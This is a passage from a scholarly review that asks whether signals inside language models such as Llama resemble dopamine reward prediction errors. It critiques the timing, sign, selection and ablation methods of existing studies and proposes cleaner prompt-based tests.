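A defender can also question how alike two mechanisms have to be. Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose a standard called 3M++ for deciding when a model explains a brain mechanism. According to *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026), an earlier standard seemed to require a fairly direct match between the parts of the model and the parts of the brain, whereas 3M++ allows for abstraction. Under 3M++, even the two clocks share something, since each counts the beats of an oscillator. A transformer and a dopamine circuit could likewise share a mechanism if both stored a value, subtracted its earlier level and used the result to revise it. That is the mechanism claim in the table, so 3M++ makes the comparison possible, but researchers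 still have to find the parts.

Cao and Yamins also reply that shared problems can force shared solutions. The harder a task is, the fewer ways there are to do it, so two systems that both succeed are more likely to be alike. They call this the contravariance principle. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of it for pairs of networks that solve a sufficiently hard task with no spare units. If a linear map can translate one network's activity into the other's in two neighbouring layers, then the individual units that the task requires must also match. A second theorem shows that a linear match at the last layer implies one at the earlier layers.

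The first theorem guarantees a match for at least m/d of a layer's units, where d is the layer's number of units and m is the minimum number the task needs. If a task needs 40 units and the layer has 4,000, the guarantee covers 1% of them. Llama, with 70 billion parameters, has far more capacity than a two-step game requires. The theorems also concern networks that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which a transformer does not do to the coordinates of its residual stream.

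The linear-attention experiments fit the principle well, since training produced TD weights only when the tasks varied enough. Fang and Rajan's results are evidence against it, because their transformer learned a different solution for each of two kinds of maze, and neither was TD learning. Brains and transformers also face different constraints, since only the transformer can access every past reward.

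### The order of discovery in neuroscience

Defenders can answer that neuroscientists also found the signal before the mechanism. Schultz, Dayan and Montague made their case in 1997 from recordings. Optogenetic evidence that the signal causes learning came in 2013, and the circuit Mesa describes came in 2025. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether to revise the theory or discard it, partly because it can fit so many results. The Transmitter notes that those who would keep it point to older findings that the alternatives cannot explain. If researchers had ignored the dopamine signal until they knew its mechanism, they might never have looked for the circuit. By the same reasoning, an incomplete account of Llama's circuit does not justify dismissing its TD-like latents.

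This is a good argument for continuing the research, but it does not support the mechanism claim. The dip at a missing reward and the blocking result in the early dopamine recordings had already ruled out several simpler signals. Neuroscientists also had to wait for optogenetics to test the signal's causal role precisely. Researchers can already record and change every number inside an open-weight transformer, so they could test the mechanism claim now.

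## Whether the model signals have the right timing and sign

As an animal learns, the dopamine response moves from the reward to the earliest cue, and firing dips at the moment an expected reward fails to arrive. A recording that blurred time or registered only increases would miss one or both of these patterns. The model studies blur time in several ways, and one study uses a tool whose output cannot fall below zero.

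### Tokens, layers and paragraphs

A transformer processes a prompt from token to token and, within each token, from layer to layer. Only the token order matches the order of events in the text. Attention in a language model covers only the current and earlier tokens, so a token's vectors can reflect what has already happened but not what comes next. The layers are steps of calculation that take place after one token arrives and before the model handles the next.

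The linear-attention network that Wang and colleagues constructed does not follow this order. Each layer updates the errors using every transition in the prompt, so later transitions can change the errors of earlier ones.

Suppose a prompt contains two trials with the same cue. Nothing follows the cue on the first trial, and a reward of 1 follows it on the second. An animal that knew nothing about the cue would have errors of 0 and then 1. The network also starts with errors of 0 and 1, but its first layer averages the two trials and sets the cue's value to 0.5, which changes the errors to −0.5 and 0.5. The network therefore has a negative error for a missing reward on the first trial, before any reward has followed the cue. Swapping the two trials would swap the errors.

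This doesn't harm the network's value estimates, which the construction is designed to produce. But it means no single token needs to carry a burst, because the error for one transition keeps changing from layer to layer. It also means we can't use these networks to predict the timing in Llama, where later rewards can't affect earlier tokens.

### Readings before each choice

In the two-step task, Demircan and colleagues measured the model's signals at the word "pick", just before each choice. After the model earns points, the text marks the end of the episode and gives the number of the next one, so the next "pick" comes about ten tokens after the reward. A burst at the reward token could have ended by then. The signal at "pick" might be a stored copy of that error, or an error recomputed for the next choice.

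In the other two tasks, the reading came closer to the event. In the grid world, it came a few tokens after both the reward and the new position. In the graph task, it came at the comma directly after each word.

The latent in block 34 jumped when the rewards or transitions changed, which shows that it responded to surprises at roughly the right step. But Demircan and colleagues did not show the response moving from reward to cue, and the two-step task gives little opportunity for that shift. A dopamine burst moves to the earliest cue because the animal cannot predict when that cue will come. In the two-step task, each episode starts right after the last and the fruit depends entirely on the model's choice, so a learner that had mastered the task would have almost no error at any step.

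The task could still show part of the movement. Suppose a Q-learner with the study's learning rate of 0.1 repeats the choices that lead to the apple and then to 9 points. Its error at the points starts at 9 and shrinks steadily, while its error at the apple starts at zero, rises to about 3.5 around the tenth repetition and then fades. Separate plots for the apple and the points could have tested for this pattern within the 30 episodes that Llama played.

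The comparison signal hides that difference because it averages the last four transitions, mixing two first choices with two second choices. A single error of 8 would appear as 2 and remain in the average for several steps. In the grid and graph tasks, Demircan and colleagues averaged over the entire history. In a plain average, the newest error would have a weight of only 1% after 100 steps, although they describe the extra smoothing as slight. A high correlation with such a signal is weak evidence of exactly when a response occurs.

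### Averages that include later text

Xu and colleagues averaged each coordinate over a paragraph, so a sharp burst at one token and a weak response throughout the paragraph can give the probe the same input. Their plots of coordinate 1517 show finer timing, but only for a few solutions.

Before this averaging, Xu and colleagues rescaled each coordinate using its mean and standard deviation over the whole response. This is a more serious problem because the input for an early paragraph then depends on text the model had not yet written.

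In a solution with ten paragraphs of equal length, one late paragraph might raise the chance of success by 0.8 while the other nine leave it unchanged. After normalisation, a coordinate that tracked the error perfectly would be 3 in the late paragraph and −0.33 in the others. If the late paragraph instead lowered the chance by 0.8, the values would be −3 and +0.33. The first paragraph's value would therefore differ between the two solutions, even if its text and its vectors were identical.

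With a discount factor close to 1, the prediction errors in a solution add up to the final score minus the first estimate of success. A probe could therefore use a hint about how the solution ended to guess whether an earlier paragraph helped or hurt.

Normalisation can also erase the size of an error. In the example, if the late paragraph had raised the chance by only 0.1, the readings would still be 3 and −0.33.

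The guided search partly addresses the first concern. The probe scores each candidate paragraph before the rest of the solution exists, so later text cannot explain why the search improved accuracy. Later text could still explain some of the correlation between the probe's output and the measured errors. Xu and colleagues could check for this by normalising with earlier tokens only, or with averages from a separate set of solutions.

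Xu and colleagues also measured errors only from the first paragraph of the answer onward, which leaves out the cue, in this case the maths question. If a model solves 75% of problems overall but has a 95% chance of solving a particular one, reading that question should produce an error of about +0.2. They did not follow the signal through learning either, because the model's weights stayed fixed and each problem appeared alone. Saved copies of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning would make this possible. As the model learns to solve a type of problem reliably, the errors during the solution should shrink and the error at the question should grow.

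### Dips in a latent that stops at zero

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in the Llama study passed every latent through a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent can therefore show a dip only if its baseline is above zero, as a dopamine neuron's is. SAE training discourages such a baseline because it penalises latent activity on every input vector, while the decoder can add a constant without a penalty. A second latent could instead become active when outcomes are worse than predicted, or the SAE could fail to capture the negative errors.

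Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) showed in *AbsTopK* that the limitation extends to other common designs. They derived the ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK versions of the SAE from one general method and found that all three force latents to be zero or positive, so a quantity with two directions splits into two latents or loses one side. Their alternative keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, regardless of sign. In one example, a single latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related design with separate learned thresholds for positive and negative activity. No one has yet used either design to search for prediction errors, but both would suit that search better than a ReLU SAE.

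The correlations in the Llama study cannot show whether the latents dipped when errors were negative. If the true errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a latent that copies the positive errors and stays at zero for all the negative ones correlates at 0.86 with the full signal, well above the best latent in the two-step task. The plots can't show this either, because they rescale both signals to run from 0 to 1. If the errors in a run range from −2 to 8, an error of zero appears at 0.2, and the plot doesn't mark it as the baseline.

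The grid world may contain better evidence. The agent lost a point at each step, so if its Q-values started at zero, as is usual, most of its early errors were negative. A latent that correlates positively with mostly negative errors has to be more active when the error is near zero than when it is strongly negative, which would be a positive baseline with dips. Plotting the latent's average activity for negative, zero and positive errors would show whether it has this pattern.

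### Outcomes that match the prediction

The coordinates that Xu and colleagues studied can be negative, so they avoid the ReLU problem, but it is hard to find the value that represents no change. Normalisation sets zero at the average for the response. In the ten-paragraph example, a paragraph that changed nothing had a value of −0.33 in one solution and +0.33 in another.

A reward prediction error should also stay at baseline when everything goes as expected, but Xu and colleagues left out all paragraphs with errors of 0.3 or less. The probe could give such paragraphs any score without affecting its results.

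On the 7-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation between the probe's output and the measured error, averaged over all layers, was 0.15 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.27 with 0.2, 0.28 with 0.3 and 0.19 with 0.4. Noise in the value estimates could hide small errors, so the low figure at 0.1 does not prove that the coordinates miss them. Noise alone would not explain the fall at 0.4, but the higher threshold also leaves fewer paragraphs to learn from.

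More completions would allow a proper test. With 100 completions at each point and a true chance of 50%, the standard error of the difference would fall to about 0.07. Researchers could then pick out paragraphs that truly left the chance unchanged and check whether the probe's output for them is close to zero.

The temporal-difference (TD) error combines a reward with the values before and after it, but the model never receives its score, so only the values before and after a paragraph can affect its signal. A peak in coordinate 1517 is therefore comparable to an animal's response to a cue that raises its expected reward, not to its response to juice. Nothing in the study corresponds to an unexpected reward or to an expected reward that doesn't arrive.

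Researchers could add a line after the answer to tell the model whether it was correct. If a signal in the model behaves like reward prediction error, then after a solution that was almost certain to succeed, it should respond little to "correct" and dip at a false "incorrect". After a solution that was likely to fail, it should burst at "correct".

### What sparse autoencoders assume about time

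Standard SAEs have a further weakness for this kind of search. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) proved in *Priors in Time* that SAE training assumes the latents at each token are independent of those at every other token. The training adds up a separate activity penalty for each token, which is statistically equivalent to multiplying separate probabilities, the rule for independent events. It also assumes that each token needs about the same number of active latents.

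Language models do not behave this way. In the two models Lubana and colleagues examined, the vectors of the previous 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variation in the current token's vector. The number of dimensions needed to describe the vectors also grew as the text went on.

They then split the activity of Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, into a slow part and a fast part of equal strength. The latents of a ReLU SAE had a similarity of 0.54 to the fast part and 0.37 to the slow part, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other standard SAE designs gave nearly the same scores.

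A TD error only partly fits the assumptions behind an SAE. In a well-trained learner, the error is brief and does little to predict the next one, so an SAE might capture it well. But the error is a difference between two levels of value, and value persists from token to token. An SAE may split that slow signal among latents that switch on and off as the text changes. Researchers could then find a latent that looks like an error without finding a steady value signal that could have produced it. Demircan and colleagues also trained their SAEs on shuffled recordings from one token per step, so the training didn't reflect the order of events.

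Newer designs account for time. Lubana and colleagues use attention to estimate the part of each vector that earlier tokens predict, and treat the remainder as new information. The predicted part scored 0.75 with the slow activity, as did the new part with the fast activity. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead trains one group of latents to stay similar between neighbouring tokens and lets the rest vary freely. A value signal should be easier to find in the predicted part or the steady group.

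However, an error-like signal in the new part would need careful interpretation, because that part is defined as whatever could not be predicted from the context. It therefore contains every kind of surprise, whether or not the model computes an error about reward.

### A cue-and-reward test in a prompt

Researchers could run the classic monkey experiment as text. The prompt would be a log with one line per minute, most reading only "quiet". Occasionally, a line would contain a cue word such as "copper", followed by one quiet minute and then a line with "10 points". The cue would have the same chance of appearing in every minute outside these three-line sequences, so the model could not predict when it would come. Each prompt would use a different cue word, so the model could not rely on a link it had learned in training.

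Unlike in an animal experiment, researchers can also copy the whole prompt history when the points are due and continue it in two ways, with "10 points" in one copy and "quiet" in the other. They can do this in every episode without affecting what the model has seen in the main version.

The table gives the errors for a simple TD learner with a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting. The value of the time between episodes stays at zero, as in the earlier worked example.

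| Episode | Cue word | "Quiet" after the cue | "10 points" when due | "Quiet" when points are due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +5 | +5 | −5 |
| 3 | +2.5 | +5 | +2.5 | −7.5 |
| After many | +10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The baseline would be the unit's activity during ordinary quiet minutes earlier in the same prompt, which avoids normalising with later text or guessing where zero lies. The word "quiet" is useful because its predicted reading in the second episode is 0 in an ordinary minute, +5 just after the cue and −5 when the points are due. The word is the same each time, so any difference must come from the context. In a few extra copies, "10 points" would appear with no cue before it, and the reading should be +10 however many episodes the model has seen.

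The response to the first cue is also a useful check. The Transmitter reports that the monkeys' dopamine cells stayed at baseline when the light first came on, so a unit that responds strongly to the first "copper" is probably detecting an unusual word.

Researchers should record every token from the cue to the line after the outcome, in every layer, and use the model's vectors directly instead of a ReLU SAE. The model might not compute the error until the punctuation after a word, so they should choose the unit, layer and token position on one set of prompts and test them on another. Coordinate 1517 is an obvious candidate. If it failed the test, it might still track progress in maths, but it would not be a general prediction error.

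The exact numbers in the middle rows matter less than the direction of change. A language model might learn the link after one episode and show its full response to the cue in the second. This would not rule out TD learning, because a deep network could run many rounds of it between two tokens. As the response to the cue grows, the readings for "10 points" and for the missing points should still both fall, staying 10 apart. Burke and colleagues found that in mice the dip developed much later than the burst at the cue. The copied prompts would show whether the same happens in a model.

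A harder version would leave out the minute numbers and vary the number of words in each quiet line. The model would then have to track the delay on its own, as the monkeys did.

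## Whether the signals are errors or something correlated with errors

A unit with the right timing may still track something other than the temporal-difference (TD) error. During learning, the error often changes along with reward, value, surprise and the number of trials so far. Suppose a cue comes before a reward of 1 on 50 trials, and on trial 51 the experimenter withholds the reward. The table shows each quantity at the time of the outcome.

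| Quantity | Unpredicted reward (trial 1) | Predicted reward (trial 50) | Omitted reward (trial 51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD error | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Value just before the outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsigned surprise | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trials so far | 1 | 50 | 51 |

Comparing an unpredicted reward with a predicted one rules out a pure reward signal, because the reward is the same in both cases. But a unit whose activity falls as value rises would also respond less to the predicted reward, as would one whose activity fades over trials. Comparing the predicted reward on trial 50 with the omitted reward on trial 51 rules out both, because the error drops by 1 even though the expected reward is the same and only one trial has passed. The error also differs from surprise because it is positive for an unexpected reward and negative for an omitted one. An unannounced reward on trial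 52 would be a further check, since the error should return to +1 and a fading signal should not recover.

The Llama study relied mainly on correlations between latents and a simulated learner's errors, but a unit can correlate strongly with those errors without encoding them. If a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 gets the same reward after the same cue 30 times, its error at the reward shrinks by 10% each time. A unit whose activity fell in a straight line over the 30 trials would have a correlation of 0.93 with that error.

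### Three conditions for a prediction error

A researcher has to calculate a prediction error before correlating a signal with it. *Axiomatic Models in Economics and Neuroscience* (Dean, 2010) lists the choices this involves. Reward could mean an amount of money or how much someone enjoys a juice, predictions could form in several ways, and the brain might compare reward with prediction by subtraction or on a logarithmic scale. A poor correlation rules out only the version the researcher chose.

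Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model*, tested all these versions at once. They borrowed a method from economics. Economists cannot observe how much people value things, but they can work out which patterns of choice would be impossible under any set of values. For a signal that responds to the outcomes of gambles, the equivalent conditions are:

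1. If winning produces a larger signal than losing in one gamble, it does so in every gamble where both can happen.
2. If winning produces a larger signal in one gamble than in another, losing does too.
3. An outcome that was certain always produces the same signal, whether it is a win or a loss.

*Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error* (Caplin, 2010) gives the theorem behind the test. With two possible outcomes, a signal meets all three conditions if and only if some assignment of rewards and predictions makes it a prediction error. With more outcomes, every prediction error still meets the conditions, but some other signals may too.

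Caplin also describes an fMRI experiment by the same team. Fourteen people played gambles in which they could win or lose $5, with a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning. Each person had $100 to play with and completed 256 trials in the scanner. The researchers excluded two people who moved too much, pooled the data from the rest and estimated the response in the nucleus accumbens to each outcome of each gamble. The next table shows how three possible signals would behave.

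| Chance of winning | Outcome | Prediction error | Reward | Unsigned surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Win | +7.5 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 25% | Lose | −2.5 | −5 | 2.5 |
| 75% | Win | +2.5 | +5 | 2.5 |
| 75% | Lose | −7.5 | −5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | Win | 0 | +5 | 0 |
| 0% | Lose | 0 | −5 | 0 |

The reward signal fails the third condition, because it differs between a certain win and a certain loss. Surprise fails the first two. A win is more surprising than a loss when the chance of winning is 25%, but less surprising when it is 75%. A correlation would be less decisive, because the reward signal would correlate with the prediction error at 0.71 if all five gambles were equally common.

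Activity in the nucleus accumbens met all three conditions. Rutledge and colleagues found that activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex did too. Activity in the anterior insula did not, so no version of the prediction-error theory can explain it. The anterior insula may respond to how much an outcome stands out, whether good or bad.

A signal can pass the test without being a TD error, because the conditions allow any rule in which the signal rises with reward, falls with predicted reward and has the same value whenever the two are equal. They do not test discounting or the shift from reward to cue. The signal could also be a mixture, because fMRI measures blood oxygen across many cells and several seconds. If some cells tracked reward and others tracked the prediction with the opposite sign, their sum would pass even though no cell computed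 an error. Caplin reports signs that the accumbens response combines two signals with different delays and sizes. *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials* (Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues, 2015) later found no single error signal in electrical recordings from the accumbens of people with epilepsy.

Researchers could run the same test on a language model by giving it prompts that state the odds of a gamble and then reveal the outcome, and checking the three conditions for each unit. The words for winning and losing should swap meanings between prompts, so that a unit cannot pass or fail by responding to a particular word. The second condition would be especially useful because training to predict text is likely to make a model track how unlikely each word is. Researchers should test single units rather than a probe's output, since the probe could compute the error itself.

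The existing experiments do not provide suitable data. The outcomes in Llama's two-step task were fixed, so the same gamble never had different results. The reasoning models that Xu and colleagues studied received no feedback on whether their answers were correct.

### Drift and false value neurons

*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) showed that slow changes can easily produce a false match. Earlier studies had reported "action-value neurons" in the striatum, cells whose firing tracks the value of one action. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions whose chances of reward change between blocks of trials. Researchers estimate the two values from the animal's choices and look for cells that correlate significantly with exactly one of them. At the usual threshold, about 10% of unrelated cells should pass by chance.

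Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this method to activity that had no connection with the values.

| Activity | Share classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated cells whose firing rate drifts at random | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey, from an unrelated experiment | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum of rats, with values from simulated sessions | 43% |

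The standard test assumes that each trial provides independent evidence. If firing and value both change slowly, neighbouring trials mostly repeat the same evidence. Longer experiments do not solve this, because two unrelated random walks typically have a correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative, however long they run, while the threshold for significance falls as the number of trials grows.

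Even without drift, cells can also be mistaken for action-value neurons when they track something correlated with value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated a learner that never calculates values and stores only how strongly it prefers one action to the other. They could still fit a Q-learning model to its choices, and 38% of the simulated cells that tracked the preference passed as action-value neurons. The preference correlates with both fitted values, in opposite directions, but in noisy data often only one correlation is significant, so the cell appears to track the value of a single action.

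In the Llama study, too, a good fit between Q-learning and the model's choices does not show that the model stores Q-values, and a latent that correlates with the value of "left" may only track how likely Llama is to choose left.

One remedy Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest is to compare each cell's activity with the values from other sessions as well as its own, because random drift should match both equally well. This reduced false detections among the drifting cells to about 10%, but it detected only 29% of the simulated cells that did track a value. In real recordings from the basal ganglia of rats, the share of apparent action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%, where chance would produce about 2%.

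Another remedy is to give each reward condition its own cue, mix the conditions at random from trial to trial, and compare late firing with the true chances of reward. In simulations, this test detected 59% of the cells that tracked a value and mistook 8.5% of the drifting ones for value cells. Researchers can separate values from preferences by also testing whether firing tracks the sum of the two values. A preference depends on their difference, which is uncorrelated with the sum if both values vary by the same amount.

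Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* with data from 27 rats and three monkeys. They first simulated unrelated cells whose activity carried over from trial to trial as much as in their real recordings. The simplest regression classified more than 10% of these cells as action-value neurons, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Including each cell's firing on the previous three trials brought the rate down to chance. So did swapping sessions, generating artificial behaviour, and two methods that scramble the timing of a cell's fluctuations but preserve their strength and speed.

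In the real recordings, most of these methods still found significant action-value signals in every rat brain area tested except the dorsolateral striatum. Fewer cells passed when the researchers swapped sessions, but the number remained above chance in several areas, including parts of the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that swapping sessions was too strict a test for their data. The better side switched after a similar number of trials in every session, so values from different sessions often resembled or mirrored one another.

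Including earlier firing in the regression removed the excess false positives for Shin and colleagues but not for Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, whose simulated cells drifted differently. A correction therefore needs testing on artificial data that resemble the recordings, as Shin and colleagues recommend. Action-value signals probably exist in the brain, but early counts of the cells carrying them were too high.

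Neither group made a claim about prediction errors, which should be less affected by this problem. A well-trained learner's errors are hard to predict from one trial to the next, so they do not drift as values do. But early in learning, errors tend to shrink together, and averaging them over several steps also makes them change slowly.

### The best latent in a long prompt

Demircan and colleagues averaged errors over four choices in the two-step task, so each run of 60 choices contained only 15 non-overlapping averages.

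They also reported the best match among many latents. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly to limit the number of comparisons, and only a few dozen latents per block were active. Still, the best of 30 latents unrelated to the error would typically correlate with it by chance at about 0.26 over 60 independent steps and about 0.53 over 15.

Chance correlations differ from run to run, so they should mostly cancel when researchers combine many runs. With 15 independent steps in each of 100 runs, the best of 30 unrelated latents would reach a correlation of only about 0.05. Searching all 80 blocks would raise this to about 0.09. If Demircan and colleagues combined the runs before choosing a latent, chance selection cannot explain their correlation of 0.58.

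But a pattern shared by all the runs would not cancel. Every run began with seven episodes of random choices, and the prompt grew longer with each step. Errors tend to be largest early in learning. In two versions of the task, the rewards or the transitions changed halfway through. A latent that tracked the length of the prompt, or how settled the play had become, might therefore correlate with the error in every run.

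The researchers could test this possibility by comparing a latent's activity in one run with the errors from that run and from each of the others. If the errors from its own run were no better a match, the latent would be tracking the pattern the runs share. They could also change the rewards at a different point in each run, which would make the runs less alike and avoid the problem that Shin and colleagues described.

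In the graph task, the researchers chose the best latent separately within each run, so combining the runs would not cancel chance correlations. They applied the same selection to transition surprise, and its much lower correlation suggests that selection alone had little effect. But they averaged the TD errors over the whole history and don't describe doing the same for surprise. In a plain average of independent errors, neighbouring values correlate at 0.995 after 100 steps. A signal this smooth produces larger chance correlations than one that varies more from step to step, so smoothing could explain part of the gap between TD error and surprise.

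Selection also affects the example plots of single coordinates in reasoning models. If one ten-paragraph solution contained a breakthrough and another contained a mistake, a coordinate that peaked and dipped at random would have a 1 in 100 chance of peaking at the breakthrough and dipping at the mistake. Among 3,584 coordinates, about 36 would do both by luck. Researchers could avoid this by picking the coordinate first and then plotting it on randomly chosen new problems.

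### Controls in the Llama study

Demircan and colleagues included several controls, and each makes a different alternative less likely.

| Control | Alternative it counts against | Alternative that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of a myopic learner | A signal about immediate rewards only | Unsigned surprise about rewards |
| Errors of a learner given random rewards | A signal that follows the agent's moves but ignores its rewards | A signal that fades as the agent settles into a route |
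| Values from the look-up model | A record of the best episode so far | A value calculated without TD learning |
| Surprise based on transition counts | Surprise from counting which word follows which | Llama's own surprise at the next word |

The random-reward control does not rule out a latent that simply fades over the prompt. A learner that gets random rewards never settles, so its individual errors stay large, and a fading latent could match the real learner's shrinking errors better than it matches these. The myopic control is more useful here because a myopic learner's errors also shrink as it learns.

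Demircan and colleagues do not describe choosing a latent on one set of runs and measuring its correlation on another, which would keep the selection from inflating the correlation. They also do not report comparisons with swapped runs, the absolute size of the TD error, or position in the prompt. Llama's surprisal for each outcome would be easy to add, because the model assigns a probability to every word that announces one. Researchers could enter all these quantities into one regression and check whether the signed TD error still helps predict the latent's activity. They could do most of this with the existing recordings.

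### Control tasks and pruning curves

Probes raise a similar problem, because a flexible probe can learn a task while relying little on what the model encodes. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task, in which each word gets an arbitrary label and a probe is trained to predict the labels from a language model's vectors. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising which label belongs to which word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov later proposed measuring how compactly a probe can describe the labels, which penalises probes that need a complex rule or a lot of data.

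Xu and colleagues' value probe for the 7-billion-parameter model has about 3.7 million weights in its first layer. They tested it on a validation set, which protects against the probe memorising individual questions but not against it relying on general cues such as length or topic. They argue that training with TD errors makes the probe depend less on fixed features of the question, but at the end of the question it has only those features to use.

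Xu and colleagues ran one comparison similar to a control task, using the next-token probe, and its top coordinates barely overlapped with the value neurons. One could check the dopamine neurons in a similar way by training the same probe to predict a paragraph's length, its position in the solution or how unlikely its words were. If the same coordinates ranked highest, they would not be specific to prediction errors.

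A flat pruning curve can also appear when the information is spread across the whole layer. Suppose each of 3,584 coordinates contains the same value signal plus independent noise with twice the signal's standard deviation. The average of all of them would correlate with value at more than 0.99, and the average of any 36 would correlate at about 0.95. The curve would look almost flat, even though the coordinates left after pruning would be no more informative than those removed. Comparing the remaining coordinates with random sets of 36, each with a newly trained probe, would show whether they are more informative than the others.

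Even if the signals are errors, the model's later layers may not use them. Xu and colleagues also rank coordinates by the size of the probe's weights, so the selection depends on the probe. A coordinate with a small range needs larger weights to have the same effect, so rescaling the coordinates can change the ranking. They acknowledge that the selected set might change if they trained the probe on different sample answers. The set might also overlap with coordinates that have unusually large values, and zeroing those could harm the model whatever they encode.

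To test whether the value neurons are specific to reward, Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% in layer 2. Accuracy fell by 38 and 40 percentage points on two sets of maths problems and by 16 on a set of science questions, but changed by less than 4 points on two tests of factual recall. This counts against a general loss of ability. However, factual answers are usually only a few words long, so the difference could still come from a small chance of error at every token, which adds up over longer answers.

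## Whether the signals are needed for learning

An animal or a model can perform worse without having learned less. To show that a signal is needed for learning, an experimenter has to change it during learning, stop, and test afterwards. Steinberg, Chang and their colleagues did this when they used light to alter dopamine activity as rats received food, and later tested the rats without the light. In language models, researchers have mostly made the change and measured its effect at the same time.

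### Before and after the outcome

In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value*, Lak, Okun and colleagues (2020) separated two moments within a single trial. A striped pattern appeared to the left or right of a mouse, which turned a small wheel to report the side. The mouse received water for a correct answer, 2.4 microlitres on one side and 1.2 on the other. The side with the larger reward switched without warning every 50 to 350 trials. The pattern's contrast varied at random, so some trials were easy and others were close to guesswork.

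The choices fitted a model in which the mouse multiplies its confidence p that it has chosen correctly by the learned value V of that side, then learns from the difference between this prediction and the reward r:

δ = r − pV

V ← V + αδ

Suppose a mouse has learned that the right side gives a reward of 2.4. If the pattern is clear, p is close to 1 and the water causes almost no prediction error. If the pattern is faint and p is 0.6, the mouse expects 1.44, so the same water causes an error of 0.96. The mouse should therefore favor the right side more after a correct choice on a faint pattern than after one on a clear pattern. The mice did this, even though it gained them nothing because the patterns came in random order. A mouse that tracked only which side currently gave more water would have had no reason to do it.

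Before the outcome, the activity of cells in the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, and of dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area reflected the predicted value pV. After the outcome, the dopamine neurons signalled δ. Lak and colleagues then used optogenetics to test which of these signals the mice needed to learn.

| | Changed before the outcome | Changed after the outcome |
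|---|---|---|
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Silencing it strengthened learning | No effect on learning |
| Dopamine neurons | No effect on learning | Later choices changed |

The prefrontal result fits the equation. If silencing halves the expectation from 1.44 to 0.72, the error grows from 0.96 to 1.68 and the mouse learns more from the same amount of water.

The dopamine signal before the outcome closely matched predicted value, yet the mice learned just as well when the researchers altered it. This is consistent with the finding by Maes and colleagues that rats needed the dopamine burst at a trained cue to learn about a new cue that came before it. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, an error at a stimulus changes the value of whatever preceded it, and in the wheel task nothing informative came before the stimulus. A test of whether a signal is needed for learning therefore has to use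 a task in which the signal could contribute to learning.

### When the model studies removed the signal

Anything a language model learns within a prompt has to pass from earlier tokens to later ones through attention. To interfere with learning, a researcher would change the model's vectors at the token that indicates a reward, then let the model process the rest of the prompt normally. The researcher would change the vectors at the token just before the choice to interfere with choosing instead.

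In the two-step task, Demircan and colleagues zeroed their TD latent before each choice and never restored it. Llama earned fewer points. It may have learned less from earlier outcomes, or it may have learned normally but been unable to use what it had learned. A third possibility is that poor choices left it with a less useful record to learn from, since it picked its own actions after the seventh episode. This third explanation does not apply to the grid and graph tasks, in which the text was the same with and without the ablation.

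Researchers could separate the latent's effect on learning from its effect on choosing by giving Llama the same record of past episodes each time and ablating the latent in different parts of the prompt.

| Ablation during the record | Ablation at the test choice | Result if the latent serves learning | Result if it serves choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Normal | Normal |
| Yes | No | Worse | Normal |
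| No | Yes | Normal | Worse |
| Yes | Yes | Worse | Worse |

The published experiment compared no ablation with ablation throughout, and both explanations predict the same result for these two conditions. The ablation during the record would also need to cover the tokens containing the points, because Llama could otherwise use the error there before the researchers removed it.

Demircan and colleagues came closer to adding a false error when they multiplied the latent by −10. If a TD learner with a learning rate of 0.1 had its errors multiplied by −10, its prediction for an option worth 5 points would go from 0 to −5, then to −15. It would eventually rank the best options last, and its predictions would correlate negatively with the true Q-values. Demircan and colleagues reported that the correlations with Q-values became much weaker, which general damage to the model could also cause.

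When Xu and colleagues zeroed value neurons, the trace of one dopamine neuron changed. They did not zero the dopamine neurons themselves or add activity to them, and they call steering the identified coordinates a natural next step.

Zeroing the dopamine neurons during a maths problem would still test performance rather than learning. A solution rarely returns to an earlier state, so the model would have little chance to use a corrected value. A test of learning would need several similar problems in one prompt, each followed by a line of feedback on whether the model's answer was right. Researchers could then zero the dopamine neurons only on the feedback lines and see whether the model still improved from one problem to the next.

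No one appears to have published the most direct test, which is to add a false prediction error to a language model and show that its value estimate then becomes false.

### What ablation does besides removing a signal

Zero is a reasonable setting for a brain cell because a silenced cell stops firing, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a network component. Suppose a coordinate averages 50 and moves up or down by about 2 with the prediction error. Replacing it with 50 removes little besides the error signal. Setting it to zero also shifts it by 25 times its usual variation, which could disrupt later layers.

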